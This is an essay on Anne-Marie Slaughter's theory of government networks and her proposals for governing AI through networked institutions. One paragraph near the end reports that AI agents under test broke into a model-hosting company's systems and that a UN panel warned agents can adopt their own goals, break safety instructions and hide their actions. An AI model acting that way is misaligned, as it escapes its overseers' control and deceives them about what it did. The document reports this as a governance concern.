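# Anne-Marie Slaughter on AI, geopolitics and global governance

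## Anne-Marie Slaughter's career and her theory of networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter (born 1958) is an American international lawyer and political scientist who writes about how governments deal with problems that cross borders. Since the 1990s she has argued that much of the answer lies in networks, meaning regular working ties between institutions or people in different countries. Her recent proposals for governing artificial intelligence build on this theory, which she set out mainly in two books, published in 2004 and 2017.

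Slaughter taught international law at Harvard Law School and became dean of Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs in 2002. In 2009 she moved to the US State Department, where she spent two years as director of policy planning, the first woman in the post. She was chief executive of the think tank New America from September 2013 to June 2026 and is now a senior advisor there, according to Princeton University's *Biography*. She will join the London School of Economics in January 2027 and become dean of its School of Public Policy in February, according to LSE's *Anne-Marie Slaughter appointed new Dean of the School of Public Policy* (2026).

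### Government networks

Slaughter's theory began with her argument in *The Real New World Order* (1997) that governments were changing from within, as courts, regulators and ministries dealt directly with their counterparts abroad. She argued that two camps had missed this change. One hoped that the United Nations and similar bodies would grow strong enough to keep order in the world, and the other thought that power was moving from the state to companies, campaign groups and regions.

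Seven years later, Slaughter (2004) expanded the essay into a book, *A New World Order*. It starts from what she calls a "tri-lemma". The world needs common rules on matters such as crime, pollution and finance. A world government that could impose them would threaten individual liberty, and no known form of democracy would work at that size. Yet if a loose mixture of companies, charities and international civil servants supplies the rules instead, voters cannot hold anyone to account. Her solution has to provide the rules without central power and keep them in the hands of accountable officials.

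Slaughter's argument begins by viewing foreign states as people already view their own governments, as courts, ministries, regulators and parliaments with separate jobs. Lawyers and diplomats, by contrast, usually treat a state as a single actor with a single will, for which the head of state or the foreign minister speaks. She then observes that the separate parts of a government can no longer do their domestic jobs wholly inside their own borders. A securities regulator whose suspects and evidence are in another country has to call the regulator there.

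When such calls become regular, with meetings, shared data and perhaps a written memorandum, they form a government network, which she defines as "a pattern of regular and purposive relations among like government units" across borders. Its members can usually work together without a foreign ministry or a new treaty. Her more ambitious claim is that enough of these networks, working alongside bodies such as the World Trade Organization, could do much of what a world government would do (make rules, apply them, settle disputes) without one existing. States would remain, and would still act as single units for some purposes, above all going to war.

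Most government networks are horizontal, linking judges with judges or bank regulators with bank regulators. A few are vertical, linking national officials to a court or commission above the state. Slaughter's main example of a vertical network is the European Court of Justice. It has no police to enforce its judgments, so it depends on member states' courts, which have coercive power behind them.

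Slaughter sorts networks by what they do. Members of an information network share techniques, data and experience. For example, the environmental agencies of the United States and Mexico compared how they set fines and how much enforcement they carried out. In an enforcement network, officials help one another apply laws to specific offenders, and regulators from richer countries train those from poorer ones. A harmonisation network brings national rules into line with a common standard, often to make trade easier. The categories overlap, but harmonisation is politically harder than the other two because a new standard helps some people at home and hurts others, who may not know that officials met to discuss it.

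The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision shows how effective the mechanism can be. As Slaughter described it in 1997, the committee consisted of twelve central bank governors, who had created it by a simple agreement among themselves. They met four times a year, followed their own rules and decided by consensus, and their decisions had no formal legal force. In 1988 they nevertheless agreed on capital adequacy requirements, which set how much of its own funds a bank must hold against its lending so that it can absorb losses before its depositors suffer. The members then put the standard into effect at home. They could do so without persuading a separate ministry because they supervised the banks themselves.

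In her 2004 book, Slaughter reports that the Basel committee's requirements sharply affected the availability of credit in the world's most important economies, and notes that some experts blamed them for contributing to a global recession. Harmonisation networks typically work under a treaty or an agreement between heads of government. The Basel governors had neither, which is why she calls their committee the "leading suspect" for people who worry about "agencies on the loose".

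### Who holds the officials to account?

Several legal scholars have pressed that worry, and she quotes them at length. Antonio Perez accused government networks of adopting "Platonic Guardianship as a mode of transnational governance", a reference to the philosopher-rulers of Plato's *Republic*. Philip Alston saw decisions moving from relatively open arenas into "the back rooms". Their concern is politics more than secrecy, because central bankers who have trained alike and meet often may come to treat a political trade-off, such as safer banks against cheaper credit, as a technical question with a correct answer. Jonathan Macey made a sharper charge about Basel itself. He argued that the regulators used the accord to protect their own autonomy, and that the Japanese officials in particular gained discretion at home by accepting constraints abroad.

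Slaughter notes that many countries deliberately shield their central bankers from day-to-day politics, and she sees no reason why the same people should face more political control when they coordinate with colleagues abroad. This argument is incomplete, because a legislature that grants a central bank independence can also limit that independence, whereas no legislature wrote the Basel Committee's mandate. Her stronger argument is that a later attempt by the committee to adopt similar regulations failed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of an all-powerful cabal. She also grants that the fear would be more justified if networks acquired the power to make rules that their members could enforce directly.

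The second half of the objection concerns rich and poor states. In 2004 she listed the committee's members as Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. She does not defend this exclusivity, and writes that networks that remain exclusive clubs "will ultimately fail" because they cannot deal with problems that reach beyond their members. She also does not think that admitting weaker countries is enough, since their officials then receive training, advice and example that come mostly from stronger countries. But she cites a few signs of movement the other way, including a group of southern African countries that formed their own "counternetwork" on securities regulation.

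Some of her remedies are practical. Governments should treat every senior official as having both a domestic and an international job, and hold them to account for both. Networks should publish what they do on linked public websites. Legislators should build their own networks to watch the regulators, and the US Congress should make agencies report when, where and why each foreign contact took place, and what resulted.

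The others are five norms for how members should treat one another. Global deliberative equality, an idea she takes from the writer and politician Michael Ignatieff, means that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to take part in the discussion, in person or through a representative. Subsidiarity, which she borrows from the European Union, means that each decision should be made at the lowest workable level, whether local, national or global. Under legitimate difference, regulators should accept that a foreign rule may differ from their own unless it offends a constitutional value. Under positive comity, regulators owe each other active help as well as restraint. For example, a 1991 antitrust agreement between the United States and the European Community let either side ask the other to act against anticompetitive conduct on the other's territory. Finally, checks and balances should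 let courts, regulators and legislators, both national and supranational, resist each other.

The first norm would change less than its name suggests. Slaughter asks for clear entry criteria, fairly applied, and for members to have an equal chance to set the agenda and challenge proposals. She does not want every country in every network, and the criteria may include a certain level of economic development. A committee of bankers could therefore comply with the norm while setting a published threshold that most of the world fails to meet. Slaughter also concedes that her principles would probably take away some of the speed and flexibility that make networks attractive.

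In 2004, she was also wary of opening governance to everyone. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical experts take part in rule-making alongside governments, as they do in ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names and addresses. The book's closest equivalent is the "global policy network", which Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, was promoting. Slaughter objected that in such networks "it is never clear who is exercising power on behalf of whom". She took seriously the political scientist Martin Shapiro's warning that they favour "experts and enthusiasts", people with knowledge or passion who do not represent the rest of the public. As a compromise, she proposed wider networks in which companies and campaigners could supply information and arguments but identifiable officials would make the final decisions. Under digital co-governance, the plan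 she later drew up with Fadi Chehadé, public, private and civic bodies would write digital rules together.

### Connection as a form of power

The closing chapter of the 2004 book contains the idea behind her next book. Slaughter follows the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes in redefining sovereignty, which usually means a state's right to be left alone, as the capacity to take part in international institutions. Under this definition, a state's ability to act depends on "the breadth and depth of its links to other states".

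*The Chessboard and the Web* (Slaughter, 2017) extends this from officials to everybody else. The chessboard is a view of world politics in which states compete, each anticipating the others' moves. The economist Thomas Schelling developed a theory of it in 1960 by analysing the Cold War as a set of bargaining games. In the web, people, companies, cities, charities and criminal gangs connect across borders, and problems come from too much connection, too little, or the wrong kind. Slaughter compares the chessboard to a school map of borders and capitals, and the web to a picture of the earth at night, where the lights show how people cluster. Both are accurate, and she wants policymakers to use both at once.

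Her first example is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded with 49 other nations in 2015. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Australia and South Korea joined anyway. In the chessboard view, that was a defeat. She thinks the mistake was urging them to stay out in the first place. If "the denser the web of relationships, the greater the influence", Washington should have encouraged its friends to join, learned from them how the bank worked, and influenced its rules through them. This counterfactual illustrates her reasoning but leaves open how much the allies that joined could influence a bank China had set up.

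Slaughter takes four measures of a member's standing in a network from network research: how many direct links it has, how close it is on average to all the others, how well connected its neighbours are, and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. She likens a member that scores high on the last measure to a trading post where two rivers meet. Everyone has to pass it, so its owner can control what gets through. Such a point is a hub when many other members connect through it, and in her later writing on US–China rivalry she treats control of hubs as a means of coercion.

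### Fitting the shape to the purpose

Slaughter wants diplomats to design the networks they use to reach people outside government, beginning with each network's shape. Diplomats tend instead to call a conference and hope that useful contacts follow. She draws on Paul Baran, a RAND Corporation researcher who in 1964 had to plan a communications system that could survive a nuclear attack. He compared three layouts. In a star, every member connects to one centre. A decentralised or "hub" network has several centres, each with its own cluster. A mesh has no centre, and Baran argued that only a mesh would survive.

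A hypothetical example with five regulators shows why. In a star, one regulator is the hub and the other four talk only to it. Those four make six pairs, all of which depend on the hub, so if it drops out, all four are isolated. In a ring, each regulator talks to two neighbours. This takes five links instead of four, but any one regulator can leave and the remaining four stay connected in a chain. The ring also spreads power more evenly, because each member is on the shortest route between only one pair, its own two neighbours, while the hub of the star stands between six pairs. However, a second loss can split the ring, and in the star any one of the four members other than the hub can drop out without cutting off anyone else.

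Large networks that grow without a plan often have a few very big hubs and many small members, as airline routes do. Slaughter, following the physicist Albert-László Barabási, notes that these networks withstand random failures well but are vulnerable to deliberate attacks on their hubs. She blames a centralised grid for the spread of India's 2012 blackout, which by her figure left 670 million people without power.

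Her first family of designs, resilience networks, has three branches: defence, response and stabilisation. For defence she generally recommends a mesh. Big city hospitals, for example, are the hubs of a health system. This suits rare diseases, which need specialists, but in an epidemic the hospitals spread the infection. So she would build a separate, dispersed set of clinics for infectious disease, permanently open or ready to open, though she admits this costs more. A mesh is also harder to seal off against a virus.

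For disaster response, Slaughter proposes a layered network, in which local centres connect to one another and to a national one. Anyone with a phone can report a collapsed building, but somebody has to combine the reports, discard the false ones and send the rest to the people who can help. A star network would be overloaded, as it would have been on 11 September 2001 if every report from New York had gone through Washington. In a mesh, nobody would have the whole picture. After the earthquake in Haiti, telecoms companies, volunteer programmers and students at Tufts University formed something like a layered network. Survivors texted a four-digit number, volunteers mapped the messages, and the coordinates went to UN responders and the US Coast Guard. This is her best example, but it fits awkwardly with a theory of design because the groups came together spontaneously.

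Besides resilience networks, Slaughter describes task networks, which get a particular job done, and scale networks, which spread something that works to many more people. Here too, the choice of ties depends on the purpose, and her shorthand is weak ties for input and strong ties for output. The sociologist Mark Granovetter found in 1973, when he studied how people find jobs, that loose acquaintances are better for bringing in new information, because they move in circles that one's friends do not. Close ties build the trust that a group needs to carry work through.

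### An open order

On this basis, she recommends an international order with three pillars: open society, open government and an open international system (Shyue, 2017, *Anne-Marie Slaughter ’80 Argues for Greater Connectivity*, in Princeton's alumni magazine). It keeps the older order of states. Agranoff (2017), a scholar of public administration, singles this out in the review *Networks and Governments* as the book's great merit, since many enthusiasts for networks write as if governments were disappearing. Under such an order, the United States could deter or bargain with the governments of Russia, China and Iran while building ties with those countries' citizens and institutions.

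But those governments can see the ties forming. During the 2011 uprising in Egypt, the regime blocked 93 per cent of the country's internet traffic. Slaughter presents this as a success for networks, because the protesters fell back on landlines, ham radio and dial-up connections. The protesters already had those alternatives, and an open order needs such spare routes in place before a government closes the main one.

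## Proposals for governing AI through networks

In 2004 Slaughter wanted identifiable officials to make the final decisions in any network that included companies and campaigners. By 2019 she had relaxed that condition for digital technology. With Fadi Chehadé, who ran ICANN from 2012 to 2016, she proposed that governments, businesses and civil society write the rules together, and she later applied much of the idea to AI.

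### Digital co-governance

Slaughter and Chehadé made the proposal in *How to Govern a Digitally Networked World* (2019), a column for Project Syndicate. They argued that existing institutions of international cooperation, which governments built for 19th- and 20th-century problems, cannot work at "internet speed", and that no group of governments can govern the digital world alone. Chehadé was then a member of a UN panel on digital cooperation that was due to report in June 2019.

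Slaughter and Chehadé wanted to tackle the use of facial-recognition data, among other issues. They did not work this case through, so the example here fills in their scheme with invented details. A central hub would call together a network of, say, privacy regulators, the firms that sell the software, the shops that use it and some civil liberties groups. The hub would make sure that people who understand the technology took part, then leave the members to run the network themselves. The members would work as equals to write a "digital norm", a rule specific enough to act on, with guidelines for carrying it out. It might limit how long a shop can keep a scan of a customer's face. Any company or country could adopt the norm voluntarily, and the hub would offer it to other networks, so that a group working on health records could borrow the parts that fit. If voluntary adoption failed, governments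 could legislate, ideally with the norm as their blueprint, but Slaughter and Chehadé wanted this only as a last resort.

Adoption is the difficult step. A shop that profits from keeping the scans has little reason to accept the limit, and although the authors want norms to contain "clear incentives" to cooperate, they do not explain where the incentives would come from. They name the Basel Committee as one of their models, but its members had authority over the banks they made rules for. In the facial-recognition network, some of the people writing the rule would work for the firms it was meant to restrain, and only the regulators could compel anyone to follow it. The threat of a law would probably be much of the reason firms adopted the rule, even though the law itself comes last.

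### Four functions and three designs

In *AI's Pugwash Moment* (2023), Slaughter and Chehadé wanted scientists, philosophers and humanitarians to start a movement for AI similar to the one that grew out of a 1957 meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. At that meeting, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, discussed the dangers of nuclear weapons. The movement they founded won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Since scores of AI principles and guidelines already existed, the new movement's main job would be to connect the people behind them and get the agreed measures carried out.

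They listed four functions for the institutions this would need: ensuring safe development and use, spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risks. The list comes from *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities.

For AI safety, Slaughter and Chehadé favoured what they called a cumulation network, in which one authoritative hub gathers information from many institutions. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. To spread AI's benefits, they wanted a network with many dispersed members to supply ideas and a few hubs to put them into practice and prevent exploitation. Each hub might serve a region or one of the UN's development goals.

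Regulation would have the loosest structure, with many hubs supporting digital co-governance, because they thought AI was too broad and fast-moving for even several central regulators to handle. This revises the 2019 plan, in which a single hub coordinated everything. By the reasoning of Slaughter's 2017 book, the new version should be harder to disable, since the other hubs could keep working if one failed.

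They offered no design for the fourth function, managing geopolitical risks. Ho and colleagues had in mind the danger that states competing for an advantage in AI will be reluctant to regulate it. They firmly matched two measures to this problem, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power, and both are hard to do through a voluntary network. The only existing example of input control they listed was the American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which those countries imposed on China without its consent. A year later, Slaughter and other co-authors suggested hotlines between rival powers, which would help them communicate but would not monitor compliance or control inputs.

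The column also concedes that a knowledge hub cannot act swiftly on what it learns, so governing AI still requires a hierarchical body that can make decisions and carry them out, such as a working UN Security Council. The United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions, so this example depends on agreement between rivals. The column offers no plan for reaching that agreement.

### ICANN and the .ru request

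Slaughter and Chehadé's main evidence is the internet, whose stability they credit to a loose group of institutions with separate jobs. For instance, the World Wide Web Consortium develops web standards, and the Internet Governance Forum hosts policy debates. ICANN manages names and addresses with help from dozens of self-organised groups and five regional bodies that allocate addresses. To show that such institutions can handle political as well as technical questions, Slaughter and Chehadé cite Ukraine's attempt in 2022 to have Russia's .ru domain removed from the internet's master directory.

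Four days after the Russian invasion, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, asked ICANN to revoke .ru and two other Russian domains and to help revoke the security certificates of websites under them. He also asked it to shut down the root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which help computers find websites. He argued that these measures would protect people from propaganda.

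ICANN refused within two days. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, told Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation that for national domains ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country concerned. Globally agreed policies gave it no right to disconnect a country unilaterally, and acting on one country's request about another would do "devastating and permanent" damage to trust in the system. He added that other companies issue the certificates and independent operators run the root servers. ICANN also had no authority to impose sanctions.

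The letter confirms the refusal, but the column wrongly describes 12 institutions as managing the master directory, known as the root zone, under ICANN's coordination. ICANN (2022) manages the root zone itself, under policies set by its community, while 12 organisations run the servers that answer queries from it. So ICANN had more control over the .ru entry than the column implies, but a rule prevented it from acting.

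The network had written that rule earlier. An email from Olive (2022), in *Reply to the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine*, shows that the network did not deliberate on Ukraine's request, because ICANN's executives answered it before telling the leaders of its community groups. The case is good evidence that a multistakeholder body can write a rule that withstands wartime pressure, but this was a rule against intervening. Governing AI will sometimes mean stopping a company from doing something profitable, and the case offers no evidence that a network like ICANN could do that.

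Even observers who agreed with the refusal saw a problem in how ICANN justified it. Lischewski (2022), in *More than Names and Numbers*, reports that experts expected removing .ru to cut Russians off from outside information, and that one commentator thought compliance would be "institutional suicide" for ICANN. But she found neutrality a weak justification for such a political decision. The internet's technical community tends to trust bodies that are neutral and get results, while governments care more about who is represented. She proposed involving ICANN's stakeholders more deeply in sensitive decisions, which would make ICANN more like the system that Slaughter and Chehadé describe.

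### Feedback in a complex system

A year after the Pugwash column, LaForge, Slaughter and 16 colleagues, among them the ecologist Simon Levin and the security expert Bruce Schneier, published *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (2024). The paper treats AI and the society around it as a complex adaptive system, one with many interacting parts whose overall behaviour changes in ways that cannot be predicted from the parts alone. Such a system can stay near one pattern for a long time and then flip to another.

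Feedback helps determine which of these happens. Positive feedback amplifies a change, while negative feedback dampens it, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. Too strong a correction can overshoot, however. The proposed governance would supply the missing negative feedback and find the points where a small intervention has a large effect.

They list five features that make AI hard to govern:

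- **Speed.** Law changes in small steps, while the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled roughly every six months since 2010. By the time the risks are clear, society may depend on the technology too much to change course.
- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can reliably forecast even many of the near-term effects, and a government that panics may lock in a bad rule.
- **Corporate power.** A handful of American and Chinese companies control the most powerful models, so they will influence governance whether or not anyone plans for it.
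- **Inequality.** Gains go first to those who are already ahead, which helps them pull further ahead.
- **Scattered harms.** Damage such as political polarisation may be slight for any one user and visible only across a whole society.

Liability is the remedy that follows most directly from feedback. If a court makes a manufacturer pay when its product injures someone, the manufacturer has a reason to make the product safer. LaForge and colleagues saw no equivalent for AI in 2024, and they firmly opposed giving AI companies blanket immunity from such claims. They put liability law at the top of a three-layer system of accountability. The bottom layer is transparency, including plain-language disclosure and better data on the effects of AI. The middle layer is voluntary standards and public pressure, which work through a company's reputation. It makes sense to start with transparency, because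 neither the public nor a court can react to harm that nobody has recorded.

But two of the paper's own five features weaken this loop. When harm is spread across millions of people, each may lose too little to sue. Lawsuits can also take years, so a ruling may concern a model the company has already replaced.

LaForge and colleagues want countries to invest jointly in public centres that offer computing power and training data to researchers and start-ups. The centres would slow a positive feedback loop in which the company with the most computing power can build the best model, earn the most from it and buy still more computing power. But a centre of fixed size would not counter the loop more strongly as the leading companies grew, as negative feedback should. LaForge and colleagues also suggest a fee on the excess profits of very large AI companies to help pay for public research. They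 present it only as a way to raise money, but it would come closer to negative feedback because it would bring in more as those companies pulled ahead.

That research would take place in a worldwide network of public-interest hubs, working on problems such as renewable energy and how powerful AI systems function. The paper proposes an effort on the scale of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It argues that when a few companies do most of the research, nobody else can notice and correct a harmful direction. This is plausible, but it is an argument for a diversity of researchers. The hubs would provide feedback only if their findings changed what the companies do, and the paper does not explain how they would.

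The global AI observatory, an idea LaForge and colleagues take from Wendell Wallach and Anja Kaspersen, has a similar gap. It would assess risks, keep a database of incidents and identify the thresholds beyond which the danger is unacceptable. In the thermostat comparison, the observatory is the thermometer, and someone else would have to control the heating. LaForge and colleagues say a suitable institution needs authority unimpeded by national borders. They think some version of the observatory could qualify, but a neutral scientific body that issues assessments would not have that authority.

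The link is weakest in their proposal to write responsible AI into the human rights system. They hope that shared principles would gently pull the system back when AI threatens privacy, but they do not describe the steps between a declaration and a company's decision. They call complexity a "useful heuristic" but acknowledge that it may not lead to specific policy tools.

### The limits of the internet comparison

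A single system of internet addresses largely enforces itself because everyone gains from it. An operator that used its own conflicting list would send its customers to the wrong websites and suffer much of the harm itself. An AI safety rule creates different incentives. Suppose two companies agree to test each new model for three months before release. This agreement does not enforce itself, because a company that skips the tests reaches customers three months earlier, while most of the harm from a faulty model may fall on other people. If each company expects the other to cheat, both have a reason to cheat.

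According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), any global effort will meet strong incentives against regulation, because the major powers and leading companies are competing for the rewards of AI. Much like Slaughter, the paper nevertheless expects many overlapping institutions to govern AI. This would let countries choose different partners for different issues and start without a treaty. But with nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate one another's work or leave gaps, and a country that dislikes one forum can move to another. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement between major powers has badly fragmented its governance. The internet is thus evidence both for and against governing through networks. Its address system works, but states have struggled to agree on how to behave online, and rules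 on AI safety resemble the second problem more than the first.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* finds that poor coordination has damaged once-close relationships between the internet's technical institutions, and that they lack a clear strategy beyond maintaining and developing the existing network. This matters for a plan whose many hubs would coordinate only loosely.

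Some AI rules do resemble internet addresses, however, in that companies too would benefit from common standards. Ho and colleagues point out that inconsistent national rules can make developers unwilling to export their products. Slaughter and Chehadé apply the internet model to harmonising regulation, where it fits best. A shared format for reporting AI accidents, for example, would probably spread more easily than a limit on what developers may build.

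The other objection is that companies may dominate any network they join, since they can afford to send people to every meeting. *ICANN Is Broken*, an opinion piece on CircleID, accuses ICANN's board of suspending an important accountability review in a way that protects dominant companies, and warns that ICANN could become "a glorified trade association". One hostile article does not prove that companies dominate ICANN, but the risk would be greater in AI, because companies also hold much of the technical knowledge other members would need.

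Slaughter and her co-authors have partial answers. In 2019 she and Chehadé argued that businesses want rules because a lack of them erodes trust and slows growth. They cited Microsoft's president, who had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" against peacetime cyberattacks, and Apple's chief executive, who wanted an American version of Europe's data protection law. Their argument may hold for a company that sells its reputation for safety, but it is weaker for one that gains most from being first. The 2019 column relies on the hub to prevent domination by keeping the networks open and inclusive, but it also denies the hub any top-down authority to overrule a powerful member.

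The 2024 paper does better on both points. Liability would make the company that skipped its tests pay for some of the damage, and public research would give other members of a network expertise of their own. But both remedies rely on national legislatures and courts, and a country that wanted its companies to win the race could decline to adopt either remedy.

### The UN panel as a knowledge hub

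The knowledge hub is the part of the 2023 plan that now has a close counterpart. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The idea came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, as Minkara notes, so the panel's creation does not show that the column had any influence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" by the UN.

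The UN's AI panel differs from the climate panel that Slaughter and Chehadé took as their model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) explains that governments review the IPCC's drafts and approve its summaries, in a cycle of six to seven years. The AI panel reports every year, can publish short briefs in between, and works without comparable government control. This suits a fast-moving technology, but the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny, and governments may find it easier to ignore a report they played no part in producing.

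The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late, a problem close to the one LaForge and colleagues had raised about speed.

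Critics question both the panel's framing and its independence. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, an omission that could carry over into the policies it informs. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. These complaints matter more for a knowledge hub than for a regulator with legal powers, because a knowledge hub's influence depends almost entirely on its credibility.

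The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI showed how quickly it could work with its first brief, in September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), attributed the breach mainly to neglected basic security. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

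An assessment within months is far faster than the IPCC's cycle. But the panel's mandate excludes military AI. The panel also cannot prescribe policy, so it cannot order OpenAI or anyone else to change how they test or train their agents. As Slaughter and Chehadé predicted of such hubs, it depends on others to act. The United States, the government best placed to regulate OpenAI, was one of two that voted against the panel's appointment.

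## AI, US–China rivalry and the middle powers

The United States and China can each disregard a UN panel, and most of the companies that build powerful AI are based in these two countries. Slaughter has changed her mind about how to deal with this. In 2019 she expected the United States to put AI to better use than China would, but by 2026 she was advising other countries to organise without Washington.

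### A bet on the United States

Slaughter made the bet in an article for Future Tense, a joint project of Slate, New America and Arizona State University, which New America republished as *What Will Really Determine the Winner…* (2019). She began with the view, common among technologists at the time, that only the United States and China had enough money and data to compete. The futurist Amy Webb counted nine companies leading the research, six American and three Chinese. Her list is now out of date, since it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

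Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had founded and run Google's Chinese business, made the case for China. He argued that applying AI would soon matter more than inventing it, and that Chinese start-ups would be better at this because they worked harder, faced fiercer competition and tailored their products more closely to users. Slaughter proposed a different measure of success instead of trying to refute him. By her measure, the strongest country would be the one whose people had the most control over their own lives. She predicted that people whose machines decided everything for them would feel purposeless and rebel, as the Romantics had during the first Industrial Revolution. The advantage would then go to the country that could best use AI to meet human needs such as care and education.

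By that measure, she bet on the United States because of its traditions of individualism, openness, rebellion and humanism. But the bet was conditional. American technology companies praised diversity while hardly changing whom they employed, and they designed products for white and Asian men when at least half the users were women. If that continued, she expected public anger, legal liability and stronger competitors. She offered no way to measure how much control people have over their lives. A country could also do well by her standard and still fall behind in the technology, which was Lee's subject.

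### Ranking the rivalry lower

By late 2022 Slaughter was more worried about the rivalry itself. In *The planetary politics of Anne-Marie Slaughter*, an episode of The China Project's Sinica podcast, she argued that the United States could not compete with China on every front and still get its help with climate change and pandemics. The Biden administration's new National Security Strategy had declared such problems as important as competition between great powers. She said they should therefore get half of officials' time and half of the seats at the table for every decision. She guessed that China and the war in Ukraine took up 70 or 80 per cent of top foreign policy officials' time.

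She used Ukraine to show what the extra seats would change. She thought the administration had handled the war well. But sanctions on Russian oil and fighting in one of the world's main grain producers were bound to hurt poorer countries, and officials responsible for food and energy could have planned for this from the start. One American envoy cannot easily negotiate a climate agreement with China while others denounce it, so equal seats would force Washington to decide what it was willing to compromise on. Slaughter was vague about what that should be. She wanted less talk of a contest between democracies and autocracies, but she would still have pushed back "very hard" if China tried to redesign international institutions to suit itself.

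She also recommended "positive competition", such as a race to cut carbon emissions. She mentioned AI only in passing, observing that talk of a Chinese threat gives American technology companies "a leg up on AI". That is a reason to examine their motives, although the race could be real even if they profit from it. Positive competition would be harder in AI than in climate policy, because Americans benefit if China cuts its emissions faster, whereas a race to release the most capable model rewards whoever spends the least time on safety tests. The idea would suit AI only if the two countries competed over something like the quality of those tests.

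In their 2024 paper on complexity, LaForge and colleagues, including Slaughter, argued that every complex system depends on regular communication among its members, whether ants touching antennae or traders watching prices. They thought adversaries need it most as AI enters areas such as military command. They therefore suggested permanent hotlines between pairs of countries, and wider forums in which rivals already feel comfortable, such as the G20 or the Pugwash conferences. If an AI system wrongly warned one country's commanders of a missile launch, a call could clear up the mistake in minutes, and both sides would want it cleared up. A hotline would help much less if one side gained from hiding something, such as the abilities of a secret model.

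They also adopted a "dual-track strategy" from work by Allison Stanger, a political scientist and co-author of the paper, and others. Under this strategy, democracies would deepen their cooperation on AI with one another on the basis of shared values, while building channels and norms with all countries on matters of mutual concern. The two efforts can conflict. The American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on chips, for example, required close cooperation among three democracies but gave China a reason to distrust later invitations to talk. Slaughter had made much the same point in the podcast, saying that people you "beat up on" all the time will be suspicious of an extended hand. The paper does not explain which effort should take priority when they conflict.

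### Democratic AI

Later that year, in the Project Syndicate interview *Anne-Marie Slaughter Says More…*, Slaughter outlined what the cooperating democracies might build. She suggested requiring AI systems to have a built-in "constitution", as Anthropic was demonstrating with its own models. Developers would train certain values into a system so that it did not depend entirely on its training data and user feedback. She asked whether those values could include checks and balances, privacy, transparency, the common good, a say for people affected by a decision, and regular rotation of power. Such "democratic AI" might then be a counterweight to "autocratic AI", which serves the interests of particular governments.

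Some of these values are easier to build in than others. A developer can train a model to refuse to reveal a person's medical records. Rotation of power concerns who controls the model, and training cannot make a company or a ministry hand over control. Anyone can also use the method, including an autocratic government, which could write a constitution for its model that put loyalty to the ruling party first.

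Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) replaced the company's list of standalone principles with explanations of why its Claude models should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases. The explanations may help a model in situations the company did not foresee, but the company still writes the text. Slaughter judged whether AI was democratic partly by whether it met people's needs and partly by "which constraints on power are built into it". A constitution of this kind constrains the model much more than it constrains the company that owns it.

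Slaughter's contrast between democratic and autocratic AI is in some tension with her 2022 complaint about dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. She softened the contrast by adding that democratic AI could come from anywhere. It would then be a type of system rather than an American product, and a country such as Canada or South Korea could build it.

### The M20

In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the world order had ruptured. He argued that middle powers, states with real influence that are not great powers, could build a new one. The following week, in *Building a middle power world order*, Slaughter proposed that Carney begin by inviting France, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Japan and the European Union to Ottawa. With Canada, they make up the G7 without the United States. He could also invite South Korea,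 Australia, Brazil, Nigeria, South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia and a few others. This group would form the core of an "M20", which could admit more members and vote as a bloc for reform inside existing institutions. She noted that the G7 also grew out of an informal summit, in 1975.

Members would first have to commit to ten principles from *A Breakthrough for People and Planet* (2023), the report of the UN's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, on which Slaughter had served. According to the report, international cooperation works when it is people-centred, representative, transparent, equitable, networked, resourced, mission-focused, flexible, accountable and future-oriented. "Equitable" means that rich and poor countries share responsibilities but do not carry equal burdens. "Flexible" allows a small group of states to try out an approach that others may adopt later, which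 is roughly what an M20 would do. "Accountable" requires rules that nobody can break with impunity. The board wanted such rules to cover companies too, because a few large firms could influence negotiations without answering for the results.

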